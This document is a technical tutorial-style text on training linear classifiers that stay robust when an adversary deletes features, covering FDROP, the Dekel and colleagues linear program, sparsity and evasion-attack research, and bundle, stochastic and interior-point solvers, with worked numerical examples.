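Each of the four contributions is now 1/3. With all features intact, the margin is 4/3, and it falls to 1 whichever feature the adversary deletes. In the quadratic program, the threshold is z = 1/3 for both examples, and all the excesses are zero.

The dual proves that no shorter w would do. The margin has to be at least 1 after each of the four possible deletions, which gives four inequalities. Take 25/28 of the inequality for deleting feature 1 and 1/28 of each of the others, so that λ = (25/28, 1/28, 1/28, 1/28). These shares add up to 1, as they should for K = 1. Feature 1 survives in 3/28 of the mixture and each of the other features in 27/28, so every acceptable w satisfies

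w · (9/28, 27/28, 27/28, 27/28) ≥ 1.

The squared length of the vector in brackets is (81 + 3·729)/784 = 81/28, so any w whose product with this vector is at least 1 must have a squared length of at least 28/81. FDROP's solution meets this lower bound exactly, since 1/81 + 3/9 = 28/81. The formula for w gives the same solution. The multipliers are α = 14/81 for each example, and (14/81 + 14/81) times the vector in brackets is (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any loss weight C of at least 14/81 therefore gives the same classifier as the strict requirement on the margins.

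This example also shows why the adversary has to spread the deletion across features. If it were certain to delete feature 1, the learner would set the first weight to zero and use w = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has a slightly smaller squared length of 27/81. Deleting feature 1 would then do no damage, so the adversary would delete one of the other features instead and cut the margin to 2/3. A 3/28 chance that feature 1 survives is just enough to justify its weight of 1/9.

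Making the classifier robust raises ‖w‖² from 1/12 (about 0.083) to 28/81 (about 0.346), a factor of 4.1. Part of this increase comes only from scaling up the weights. Multiplying the SVM's weights by 4 would also give a worst-case margin of 1, but it would raise ‖w‖² to 4/3, nearly four times FDROP's value. The scaled weights would be (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which differ from FDROP's only in the first entry. Reducing that entry from 1 to 1/9 leaves the worst-case margin unchanged.

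An example's distance from the class boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖, so it does not depend on the scale of w. For the intact examples, this distance is 3.46 with the SVM and 2.27 with FDROP. After the worst deletion, it is 0.87 with the SVM and 1.70 with FDROP. FDROP therefore has about a third less tolerance than the SVM for small shifts in all the features at once, but nearly twice the remaining distance when one feature is deleted.

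The same calculation for larger budgets gives the following results.

| K | Weights | ‖w‖² | Intact margin | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SVM) | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 0.083 | 1 | all zero |
| 1 | (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.346 | 4/3 | (25/28, 1/28, 1/28, 1/28) |
| 2 | (1/6, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.778 | 2 | (13/14, 5/14, 5/14, 5/14) |
| 3 | (1/3, 1, 1, 1) | 3.111 | 4 | (27/28, 19/28, 19/28, 19/28) |

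Once the contributions are equal, a larger budget changes only the scale of the weights in this example, so the classifiers for K = 1, 2 and 3 make the same predictions on every input. The scale would matter in a bigger training set, because a learner who faces a high penalty may accept losses on some examples to keep the weights small. With K = 4 the adversary can delete every feature, so no weights satisfy the requirement.

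### Why choosing features to keep is harder

FDROP's adversary looks for the features that matter most, which is close to what feature selection does. Feature selection is the task of finding a small set of features that is enough for good predictions. For one example and a fixed w, the two tasks have the same answer. The K features with the largest contributions do the most damage when they disappear, and they also leave the highest margin when they are the only ones kept. (Globerson and Roweis write that the best features to keep have the "minimum" contribution, which is a slip for the maximum.)

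The tasks differ when the learner also chooses w. For a single example x = (1, 1) with label +1, the loss is [1 − min(w₁, w₂)]₊ if the adversary deletes the more useful feature, and [1 − max(w₁, w₂)]₊ if the learner keeps that feature and drops the other.

| w | Loss after the worst deletion | Loss with the best feature kept |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2), halfway between | 1/2 | 1/2 |

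Halfway between the two classifiers, the deletion loss is below the average of its values at the two ends, as convexity allows. The selection loss is the minimum of several convex functions rather than the maximum, so it need not be convex, and here its halfway value is above the average of its own end values. Averaging two classifiers that rely on different features protects against deletion, but it raises the loss when the classifier may use only one feature.

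Duality does not help with selection. The learner minimises over the weights and the choice of features, so there is no inner maximisation to replace, and the products of weights and selection variables remain. Allowing fractional choices does not work either, because without a penalty on w, the learner could keep a fraction K/d of every feature, multiply all the weights by d/K, and recover the full classifier despite the limit on features.

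Whether every example has to share one set of features makes a separate difference.

| Problem | Finding the best set for a fixed w | Convex in w |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the worst K from each example (FDROP) | sorting | yes |
| Delete the same worst K from all examples | NP-hard | yes |
| Keep the best K for each example | sorting | no |
| Keep the same best K for all examples (feature selection) | NP-hard | no |

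Globerson and Roweis say that the last case requires going through the possible sets. In this case, suppose all examples are positive, all weights are 1, and each feature is either 0 or 1. An example then has a loss of 1 if it contains none of the kept features and 0 otherwise. Minimising the total loss means choosing K features so that as many examples as possible contain at least one of them. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so this case is NP-hard too. FDROP is the only one of the four problems that is easy in both respects.

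Feature selection can be practical even though it is NP-hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reviews exact methods that search the possible feature sets and discard large groups of them at once. For linear regression, where choosing the best subset is also NP-hard, such methods found provably optimal answers with hundreds to a few thousand features in 2016. A 2026 method that runs on graphics processors handles problems with up to 100,000 features. *Cross-validated feature selection using least-squares support vector machines for binary classification* (2026) lists similar work on SVMs that may use only a limited number of features, covering formulations with integer variables, decomposition methods and relaxations. These methods need specialised search, whereas FDROP needs only an ordinary quadratic programming solver.

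Globerson and Roweis therefore suggest using FDROP as a tractable substitute for feature selection, by training it and recording which features its adversary tends to delete. They report, without giving figures, that this performed about as well as InfoGain in initial evaluations. InfoGain is a standard method that ranks features by how much each one alone reveals about the class. They also warn that the features whose loss hurts most are not necessarily the most informative individually.

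The (3, 1, 1, 1) example shows a practical difficulty with this idea. FDROP tends to equalise the largest contributions, and in that example all four are equal, so sorting them does not show which feature to select. The dual variables still distinguish the first feature, with λ equal to 25/28 for it and 1/28 for each of the others. The first is also the right feature to keep if the learner may use only one, because it reaches a margin of 1 with the smallest weight.

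## A linear program for features of unequal value

FDROP's adversary can delete any K features, so deleting a decisive blood test counts the same as deleting a patient's height. Dekel and colleagues instead give each feature j a value v_j ≥ 0, and the adversary may delete any set of features with a total value of at most N. If every value is 1, N is the same as the deletion budget K.

A feature's value can express how informative the designer believes it to be. Dekel and colleagues (2008) add that it can also be the cost of obtaining the feature, such as the price of a medical test. Neither necessarily reflects how hard the feature is for a real adversary to delete, since a spammer can drop "prize" as easily as "the", even if "prize" is much more useful to the filter. Dekel and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which features matter can protect them, for example by putting more fault-tolerant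 sensors behind the important pixels of a camera. Without such protection, high values for informative features weaken the guarantee, because they rule out some of the most damaging deletions.

Suppose four features have values 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the budget is N = 2. The adversary can delete one or two of the features with value 1, but never the first feature, because its value exceeds the budget. The total value is 6, so the remaining features always have a combined value of at least 6 − 2 = 4. P is this minimum, the total value minus N.

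### A required margin that grows with what survives

Write J for the set of surviving features and V(J) for their total value. Dekel and colleagues train the classifier with this program:

minimise over w, b and ξ: (1/m) · Σᵢ ξ_i

subject to

- y_i·(b + Σ_{j in J} w_j·x_ij) ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i for every example i and every set J that the adversary can leave behind
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example i
- |w_j| ≤ B for every feature j

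If the adversary uses its whole budget, V(J) equals P and the required margin is 1, as in the ordinary hinge loss. If it uses less, the required margin is larger. In the four-feature example, the classifier needs a margin of 1 after two deletions, 1.25 after one and 1.5 on the intact input. V(J) is never below P, so any example that the adversary can get misclassified has a loss of at least 1. The average loss is therefore an upper bound on the share of such examples in the training set.

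FDROP requires only a margin of 1 after the worst deletion. Dekel and colleagues want the classifier to be more confident when fewer features are missing, since real faults often do less damage than the budget allows. They also argue that if many features carry overlapping information, the margin should grow naturally with the number of surviving features. Their approach works only when the features have this redundancy.

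When the features have equal value and there is no bias, a classifier that has zero loss after every full deletion also meets the extra requirement. If the contributions of any P features add up to at least 1, the average contribution in any larger set is at least 1/P, so s surviving features give a margin of at least s/P.

The extra requirement does matter for examples that the classifier cannot get right. A classifier whose weights and bias are all zero has a loss of 1 per example under FDROP. Under this linear program, its loss is the total value divided by P, which is 1.5 in the four-feature example and 2 whenever the budget covers half the total value. Hard examples therefore have more influence on training, and the average loss is a looser bound on the number of errors.

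The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, but the first line contains one constraint for every set of features the adversary can leave. For the spam data set with 57 features, equal values and N = 10, this gives more than 43 billion constraints per email.

### From billions of constraints to about a hundred

V(J) is a sum over the surviving features, so each of them accounts for v_j/P of the required margin. Write c_j = y·w_j·x_j for the contribution of feature j to one example, as before. The constraints for that example then say that

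y·b + Σ_{j in J} (c_j − v_j/P) ≥ −ξ for every allowed J.

Only the set with the smallest left-hand side matters. To find it, let τ_j be 1 if feature j survives and 0 if the adversary deletes it. The adversary's problem is the integer program

minimise y·b + Σ_j τ_j·(c_j − v_j/P), where each τ_j is 0 or 1 and Σ_j τ_j·v_j ≥ P.

If the minimum is at least −ξ, all the constraints for that example hold.

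Dekel and colleagues say only that this integer program may be difficult to solve directly. It is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the chosen items are the features that the adversary deletes, and feature j has value c_j − v_j/P to the adversary and weight v_j. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but sorting solves it when all the weights are equal, as in FDROP.

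Dekel and colleagues therefore let each τ_j take any value from 0 to 1, so that a feature can partly survive. The relaxed problem is easy to solve because the adversary can simply delete features in decreasing order of contribution per unit of value, c_j/v_j, and delete only part of the last one if the budget runs out. It stops early if the next feature's ratio is below 1/P, because deleting that feature would lower the required margin by more than the actual margin.

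By their lemma, some optimum of the relaxed problem has at most one fractional τ_j. The argument is the same as for FDROP's fractional deletions, except that the adversary shifts deletion towards the feature with the higher c_j/v_j while keeping the total surviving value fixed. One fraction can remain because the values of whole features may not add up to exactly P. A feature with zero value uses none of the budget, so the adversary never needs to split it.

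The relaxed problem is a linear program, and its dual has a multiplier λ for the requirement that features worth P survive and a multiplier α_j for each limit τ_j ≤ 1:

maximise y·b + P·λ − Σ_j α_j, where c_j − v_j/P ≥ λ·v_j − α_j and λ and all the α_j are at least 0.

The quantity λ + 1/P works like FDROP's threshold z, except that it applies to the contribution per unit of value.

The learner needs the adversary's minimum to be at least −ξ. By duality, this is true if some choice of λ and α_j brings the dual objective up to −ξ, so the learner can choose these multipliers along with the weights. The complete program is

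minimise over w, b, ξ, λ and α: (1/m) · Σᵢ ξ_i

subject to the following constraints for every example i and feature j:

- P·λ_i − Σ_j α_ij + y_i·b ≥ −ξ_i
- y_i·w_j·x_ij − v_j/P ≥ λ_i·v_j − α_ij
- α_ij, λ_i and ξ_i are at least 0
- |w_j| ≤ B

For m examples and d features, the linear program has m(d + 2) + d + 1 variables and m(2d + 3) + 2d inequalities. Each email in the 57-feature data set needs 117 constraints instead of more than 43 billion. For 100 digit images of 784 pixels, the program has 79,385 variables, the same number as FDROP. That is still many for a general-purpose solver, and Dekel and colleagues wrote their own.

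### How close the compact program comes

Theorem 1 in both versions of the paper compares the compact program with the full one. It has three parts.

1. The weights, bias and losses from the compact program satisfy every constraint of the full one, so the compact program never understates the loss.
2. If every v_j is 0 or 1, they are also optimal for the full program.
3. For other values, the two optimal average losses differ by at most B, provided that every x_j lies between −1 and 1.

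The first part holds because the relaxed adversary has all the options of the real one and some more.

The second part also needs N to be a whole number, a condition that the lemma includes but the theorem omits. With values of 1 and N = 0.5, the real adversary cannot delete anything, while the relaxed one can delete half a feature. If N is whole, P is whole too. When one feature of value 1 partly survives, the total surviving value is then a fraction above a whole number that is at least P. The adversary can therefore delete the rest of that feature without taking the total below P, and doing so never weakens the attack. The result also holds when all features share some other value, since dividing the values and N by that number leaves the problem unchanged.

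For the third part, take the weights that are optimal for the full program and suppose the relaxed adversary splits one feature. Restoring that feature completely gives a set that the real adversary could also leave. The restoration raises the adversary's objective by no more than the feature's contribution, which is at most B when |x_j| ≤ 1. The relaxation therefore overstates the loss of each example by at most B, and the average by at most B as well. (The 2008 version has an extra margin parameter γ, and its limit is B/γ.)

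The four-feature example shows how pessimistic the relaxation can be. The contributions are 3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with values 3, 1, 1 and 1, N = 2, P = 4 and no bias. After subtracting v_j/P, the features add 9/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12 to the adversary's objective. The real adversary cannot delete the first feature, because its value exceeds N, so it deletes two of the others and lowers the objective to 9/4 + 1/12 = 7/3. The relaxed adversary can delete part of the first feature, and prefers to because that feature contributes 1 per unit of value, compared with 1/3 for the others. It deletes two thirds of it, which uses all of N, and lowers the objective to 3/4 + 3/12 = 1.

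Both results are positive, so the loss is zero either way. With a bias that lowers the margin by 1.5, the true minimum would be 5/6 and the relaxed minimum would be −1/2. The compact program would assign a loss of 1/2 to an example that meets every requirement of the full program, and training would adjust the weights to prevent an attack that cannot happen.

A simple partial repair is to fix τ_j at 1 before taking the dual whenever v_j exceeds N, since the adversary can never delete such a feature. In the example, this leaves three features of equal value and gives the correct minimum of 7/3. Splits can still occur among the features with v_j ≤ N.

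How much a gap of B matters depends on the number of useful features. All-zero weights achieve an average loss equal to the total value divided by P, so the guarantee is empty if B is larger than that ratio. Without a bias, B must be at least the ratio divided by d to reach the required margin on an intact example. For 784 pixels and a budget of half the total value, the ratio is 2 and B must be at least about 0.003. The guarantee can therefore be tight when there are hundreds of useful features, but it is loose when there are only ten features.

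### Why the weights have a bound

The SVM and FDROP both penalise ½‖w‖², while Dekel and colleagues limit the largest absolute weight, which is the L∞ norm of w, to B. This keeps the program linear and simplifies their statistical analysis, but they chose it mainly because it produces dense classifiers, which spread their weight over many features. If every x_j is between −1 and 1, no feature can contribute more than B to the margin, so K deletions can lower the margin by at most K·B.

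By contrast, penalising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, produces sparse classifiers, in which most weights are exactly zero. Dekel and colleagues argue that sparsity makes a classifier more vulnerable to deletion and corruption.

The earlier training points, x = (3, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and −x with label −1, show the difference. Each of the first three rows of the table gives the weights that minimize a different norm while reaching a margin of 1 on the intact points. The last row gives FDROP's weights for K = 1, rescaled to the same margin.

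| Choice of weights | Weights | Margin after the worst single deletion | Shift in every feature that cuts the margin to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 norm | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| Smallest ‖w‖ (SVM) | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | 1/4 | 2 |
| Smallest L∞ norm | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| FDROP, rescaled | (1/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 3/4 | 1.2 |

The sparse classifier loses its whole margin when the adversary deletes the one feature it uses. Minimising the largest weight preserves half the margin, but FDROP preserves three quarters because it also accounts for the first feature being three times as large as the others. A small L∞ norm therefore cannot replace the adversary's constraints, and Dekel and colleagues use both.

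Their linear program gives a less definite answer than FDROP on these points. Let all values be 1 and N = 1, so P = 3. If the adversary deletes the first feature, the other three weights must sum to at least 1. The smallest bound that allows zero loss is therefore B = 1/3, which forces each of those three weights to equal 1/3. If the adversary deletes one of the other features, the first weight must satisfy 3w₁ + 2/3 ≥ 1, so w₁ must be at least 1/9. The intact points need a margin of 4/3, which gives the same condition.

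Any first weight from 1/9 to 1/3 is optimal for the linear program, so the result depends on the solver. FDROP's penalty on ‖w‖² leads to a first weight of 1/9, which makes all the contributions equal. With w₁ = 1/3, all the weights are equal but the contributions are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The worst-case margin is still 1, and the intact margin rises from 4/3 to 2.

The bound B must be small enough to exclude weights that rely too heavily on one feature. With B = 1, the program would also accept (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is the SVM's solution multiplied by 4 and can lose three quarters of its margin when one feature is deleted. But if B is too small, losses are unavoidable. With B = 1/4, the last three features contribute at most 3/4 in total, so both points have a loss of at least 1/4.

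### When sparse weights help and when they hurt

At the end of their journal article, Dekel and colleagues note that machine learning research had been moving towards sparse classifiers while their method required dense ones, and they recommend further work on this conflict. Researchers who study evasion attacks, in which someone alters a malicious input until a classifier accepts it, have since found that whether sparse or dense classifiers are more robust depends on what the attacker can change.

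Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, start from a result in robust optimisation. Under mild conditions, minimising the hinge loss against an attacker who can move the training points by a limited total amount is the same as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on a norm of w. The norm depends on how the movement is measured. If the attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, the margin falls by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the penalty uses the L1 norm. If the attacker has a total amount of movement to distribute across features, the margin falls most when all of it goes to the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the penalty uses the L∞ norm.

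The last two columns of the table show this conflict. Ranking the four classifiers by robustness to deletion gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by how large a shift in all features at once they tolerate.

Deletion resembles the second kind of attack but is more limited, because an adversary who deletes a feature can only move it to zero and has to choose another feature to do more damage. The L∞ penalty protects against an attacker who can push one feature any distance the budget allows, and it does not account for how large each feature is in the data.

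Demontis and colleagues tested five versions of the SVM on spam, using 200 word features, and on PDF malware, using counts of 114 keywords. The version with the L∞ penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. They also proposed a weighted mix of the L1 and L∞ norms, which gave much sparser weights and still resisted the attacks reasonably well. An attacker might prefer to change many pixels slightly in an image of a handwritten digit, and the ordinary SVM withstood that kind of attack better than the L∞ version.

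*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) provides better evidence for limiting each weight, because its classifier, Sec-SVM, is an ordinary SVM with upper and lower bounds on the weights and no worst-case loss. The paper presents the connection between the L∞ norm and security as new to adversarial machine learning, although Dekel and Shamir had bounded the weights for much the same reason in 2008. If features lie between 0 and 1, changing K of them lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is at most K times the largest.

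The experiments used 10,000 features and about 127,000 Android apps, 5,615 of them malicious. The attacker knew the classifier and could add features or remove some of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware.

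The evenness of a classifier's weights is not a reliable measure of its security, however. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2016), Zhang, Chan and colleagues trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between the evenness of a filter's weights and the average number of words a spammer had to change to get past it. They suggest that this is because evenness depends only on the weights and not on the data. Similarly, when Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers on PDF files, their mixed-norm classifier had less even weights than the ordinary SVM but was more secure. Their attacker could only add keywords, so weights that mattered only for removing keywords did not affect security.

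These results narrow the case for dense classifiers but do not contradict it. A classifier is robust if an attacker cannot remove its margin with a few allowed changes. Spreading weight evenly across features helps only if the features are of similar size, occur in the same examples and are equally easy to change.

A classifier can also use fewer features without becoming easy to evade. Zhang and colleagues selected words both for accuracy and for the number of changes a simulated spammer would need to make to evade the filter. Using 100 to 400 of 500 words, their filters detected significantly more altered spam than filters built by ordinary feature selection, and were not significantly less accurate on unaltered mail.

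Several papers recommend sparsity as a defense against small shifts in every feature. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) defends a linear digit classifier by making its input sparse before classification. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links sparse weights in linear classifiers to robustness against the same type of attack. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026), training a linear classifier on such shifts has an effect similar to an L1 penalty, so worst-case training can also produce sparse weights.

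Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated how much the choice of penalty matters for linear classifiers with very many features and examples. Matching the penalty to the attack, as Demontis and colleagues recommend, can improve both robustness and accuracy, and the choice matters more as the attack gets stronger and data get scarcer. The paper's exact results assume Gaussian data and do not cover an attacker limited only by the total change across all features, the case closest to deletion.

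The type of sparsity also matters in neural networks. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that removing whole groups of weights makes a network less robust to small shifts, and that an L1 penalty can offset this harm. It also reports that the penalty does not offset the harm from compression that simplifies the weight matrices as a whole.

Limiting each weight also doesn't limit how many features an attacker can add. In November 2026, when Sec-SVM was still a standard point of comparison for malware detectors, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) pointed out in *More Is Never Less* that enough harmless-looking additions can outweigh any evidence of malice in a linear score. With smaller weights the attacker needs more additions, but each one still lowers the score.

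## Training on large data sets

The quadratic program for FDROP and the linear program for features of unequal value both have a variable for every feature of every training example. Teo and colleagues estimated about 10⁷ variables for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and judged a quadratic program of that size impractical. Their figure fits a problem with two of the ten digits, which has about 14,000 images of 784 pixels. All 70,000 images would need 55 million variables. The spam data set, with 4,000 training emails and 206,908 words, would need more than 800 million unless the program leaves out the words absent from each email.

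Almost all of these variables describe the adversary's choice of deletions. For any fixed w, sorting the contributions gives the same deletions, so an algorithm can search over the d weights alone and recompute the deletions whenever the weights change.

### The subgradient of the worst-case hinge loss

Such a search needs to know how the loss changes with the weights. For a smooth function, the gradient gives this information. The worst-case hinge loss has corners where the adversary switches to a different set of deletions or where the loss reaches zero, and it has no gradient there. A subgradient takes its place. A subgradient of a convex function f at w is any vector g for which

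f(w′) ≥ f(w) + g·(w′ − w) for every w′.

The right-hand side is a plane that touches the function at w and never rises above it.

From each example, the adversary deletes the K features with the largest contributions, leaving x̃. The chapter in the volume edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues gives −y·x̃ as a subgradient when the worst-case loss is positive, and zero when the loss is zero. The vector −y·x̃ is a valid subgradient because the adversary can still make the same deletions if the weights change to w′. The worst-case loss at w′ is therefore at least 1 − y·w′·x̃, which is the plane in the definition of a subgradient. If several features tie for the last place in the top K, any choice among them gives a valid subgradient.

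A step against the subgradient adds a multiple of y·x̃ to the weights. This is close to the update of Rosenblatt's perceptron from 1958, which adds y·x whenever it misclassifies an example. The difference is that the new step uses only the features that survive. With the penalty ½‖w‖² included, a step of size η on a single example is

w ← (1 − η)·w + η·C·y·x̃ if the loss is positive, and w ← (1 − η)·w otherwise.

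Take the earlier classifier w = (3, 2, 1, 1) and the example x = (1, 1, 1, −1) with label +1 and K = 2, and let C = 5 and η = 0.1. The adversary deletes the first two features, so x̃ = (0, 0, 1, −1) and the loss is 1. The step gives

0.9·(3, 2, 1, 1) + 0.5·(0, 0, 1, −1) = (2.7, 1.8, 1.4, 0.4).

The step shrinks the weights of the two deleted features by a tenth and adds nothing to them. In an ordinary SVM, this example would have a margin of 5 with all features intact and no loss, so the step would shrink all four weights equally. Two more steps give the following results.

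| | Weights | Features the adversary deletes | Margin after deletion | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Step 1 | (2.7, 1.8, 1.4, 0.4) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 6.33 |
| Step 2 | (2.43, 1.62, 1.26, 0.36) | 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 5.62 |
| Step 3 | (2.19, 1.46, 1.63, −0.18) | 1 and 3 | 1.63 | 4.80 |

After the third step, feature 3 contributes more than feature 2, so the adversary deletes feature 3 instead. The best weights for this example are (½, ½, ½, −½), where the objective is 0.5. Steps of a fixed size would get near these weights but keep jumping around them, because the subgradient does not approach zero near a corner as a gradient does near a smooth minimum. Practical methods therefore shrink the steps over time or make better use of the subgradients.

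### The bundle method

A plain subgradient step uses a plane once and forgets it. A bundle method keeps all the planes and takes the highest of them at each point as an approximation of the loss from below. The *Dataset Shift* chapter trains FDROP with a version called BMRM, which Teo, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2010), in *Bundle Methods for Regularized Risk Minimization*, describe in full. Without a bias, it works as follows:

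```
input: training examples, K, C, tolerance ε
w ← 0,  best ← infinity,  planes ← empty list

repeat
    for each example i:
        x̃_i ← x_i without the K features with the largest y_i·w_j·x_ij
        loss_i ← max(0, 1 − y_i·w·x̃_i)
    R ← sum of all loss_i
    g ← −(sum of y_i·x̃_i over the examples with loss_i > 0)

    if ½‖w‖² + C·R < best:
        best ← ½‖w‖² + C·R,  w_best ← w

    add the plane  R + g·(u − w)  to the list, as a function of u
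    solve the small quadratic program
        minimise over u and ξ:  ½‖u‖² + C·ξ
        subject to  ξ ≥ 0  and  ξ ≥ every plane in the list
    w ← the optimal u,  lower ← the optimal value
until best − lower < ε

return w_best
```

Every plane lies below the true loss, so the optimal value of the small program is never higher than that of FDROP. Since the FDROP objective at any w is at least FDROP's optimal value, the gap between the objective at w_best and the small program's optimal value limits how far w_best can be from optimal. The algorithm stops once this gap is small enough.

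On the single example above, the algorithm finishes in three rounds. At w = 0 all contributions are zero, so the adversary may delete any two features, say the first two. The objective is 5, and the small program returns (0, 0, ½, −½) with a lower bound of 0.25. The adversary then deletes features 3 and 4, which raises the objective to 5.25. With the new plane added, the program returns (½, ½, ½, −½) with a lower bound of 0.5, which equals the objective there, so the gap is zero. The newest weights are not always the best so far, as the rise from 5 to 5.25 shows. The version in the *Dataset Shift* chapter compares the lower bound only with the objective at the newest weights, so it can run longer than necessary. The 2010 version uses the lowest objective found so far.

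Teo and colleagues (2010) proved that the number of iterations grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. An earlier analysis of SVMStruct, a closely related solver, had given a bound proportional to 1/ε². Saha, Zhang and Vishwanathan (2009), in *Lower Bounds for BMRM and Faster Rates for Training SVMs*, showed that the 1/ε rate cannot be improved in general. They constructed a problem in which the gap after t iterations is at least a constant divided by t, as long as there are more than 2t features.

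The guarantee greatly overestimates the number of iterations needed in practice. For the spam task, with emails scaled to unit length and C = 1.25, it ensures a gap below 0.001 per email only after about 40 million iterations. The *Dataset Shift* chapter reports convergence after a few hundred iterations at most.

Saha and colleagues also give a method for the ordinary hinge loss that needs only about 1/√ε iterations. The method extends to losses made of a small number of linear pieces, but not to the worst-case hinge loss, which has a piece for every possible set of deletions.

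Each iteration goes through the data once, taking time and memory proportional to md. The small quadratic program has one constraint per plane, so its size depends on the number of iterations, not the size of the data. With 206,908 features, each plane takes about 1.7 megabytes of memory, so 300 planes need half a gigabyte. Teo and colleagues describe a variant that merges all the older planes into one. A short formula then gives the next w, so no quadratic programming solver is needed. In their tests on the ordinary hinge loss, this variant converged more slowly but still faster than the guaranteed rate.

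The adversary chooses deletions for each example separately, so the work divides easily among machines. Each machine computes the deletions for its own examples and sends back one total loss and one subgradient. On a data set with about a million examples, the time to compute losses and subgradients was almost inversely proportional to the number of processors. The total time fell less, because loading the data and solving the small optimization problem did not speed up as much.

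### Learning from one example at a time

In 2007, Teo and colleagues also adapted Pegasos, a stochastic method for training SVMs. "Stochastic" here means that each step uses one example instead of the whole training set. In step t, the algorithm finds the worst deletions for that example and sets

w ← (1 − 1/t)·w + (C·m/t)·y·x̃,

leaving out the second term if the loss is zero. This is the subgradient step from before with η = 1/t, and the factor m makes one example stand in for all of them. If w becomes longer than √(2Cm), the algorithm scales it back to that length. The optimal weights can't be longer, because their penalty alone would then exceed the whole objective at w = 0.

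A stochastic step takes about as much computation as sorting one example, whereas each iteration of the bundle method has to process all m. The theorem in the paper limits the average excess loss after T steps to an amount proportional to C·m·(1 + log T)/T, and applies the same limit to the average of the weight vectors. This works on average if the algorithm draws examples at random, but the argument can fail when it takes them in a fixed order, as the published pseudocode does. Shuffling the data is a sensible precaution anyway, since a long run of emails from one class would pull the weights toward that class. Stochastic steps also provide no lower bound, so the user cannot tell how close the weights are to optimal. Dekel and colleagues used a stochastic version of FDROP as a competitor for their own methods.

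Neither the bundle method nor the stochastic method depends on the details of deletion. Teo and colleagues state the general principle that the worst-case loss over any set of perturbations is convex in w, and that training needs only a procedure that finds the worst perturbation for a given example and classifier. The set can be infinite, does not need a convenient formula, and can depend on the label. For example, reflecting an image left to right is harmless for a 0 or an 8, but not for a 2.

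One experiment applied the principle to digit images with 20 perturbations, including small shifts, rotations and changes of size, few enough for the procedure to try them all. The usual alternative, adding every altered copy to the training set, produced a classifier that had to store about twice as many training images as the one trained on worst cases. The principle does not help when the adversary deletes the same features from every example, because finding the worst deletions is then NP-hard.

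Subgradient steps remain slow when the user wants an accurate solution. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, where the adversary can move each input a limited distance. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, their specialised regression solver took less than five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day. For classification, they add one variable for the adversary's damage, which makes the problem smooth if the loss is smooth. The error after k iterations then falls as 1/k, or 1/k² with an accelerated version, compared with 1/√k for plain subgradient steps.

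One variable is enough because a distance-limited adversary reduces every example's margin by the same amount, which depends only on w. Deletion reduces the margin by an amount that differs between examples, so the same method would need separate variables for each example, making the program as large as the original.

### An interior-point solver for the linear program

Dekel and colleagues kept the extra variables and looked for a faster way to handle them. In 2008 they used GLPK, a free general-purpose solver. It could not handle their full training sets, so they split the data into random chunks, trained on each chunk and averaged the weights. The average still satisfies the weight bound B, but it is not the optimum for the whole training set. For the 2009 article they wrote their own solver, because they found general solvers inefficient on this program even when those solvers exploit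 sparsity.

The algorithm is an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the region that the constraints allow instead of along its edges. In theory, the number of iterations can grow with the square root of the number of constraints, but in practice it hardly grows, and they consider 100 iterations a fairly safe limit. Nearly all the work in an iteration is solving a system of linear equations to find the next direction. The system has one unknown for each of the program's m(d + 2) + d + 1 variables, so solving it naively would be impractical.

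Its structure makes it manageable. Each example has d + 2 variables of its own: the multipliers α_ij and λ_i and the loss ξ_i. No constraint contains such variables from two different examples, so the examples affect one another only through w and b. If the solver lists the unknowns example by example, the non-zero entries of the matrix form m square blocks along the diagonal and a border of d + 1 rows and columns for w and b. The solver then proceeds in four steps:

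1. For each example, solve its block to express the example's own unknowns in terms of the changes in w and b.
2. Substitute these expressions into the border equations, which leaves d + 1 equations with d + 1 unknowns.
3. Solve those equations for the changes in w and b.
4. Substitute the changes back to get the unknowns of each example.

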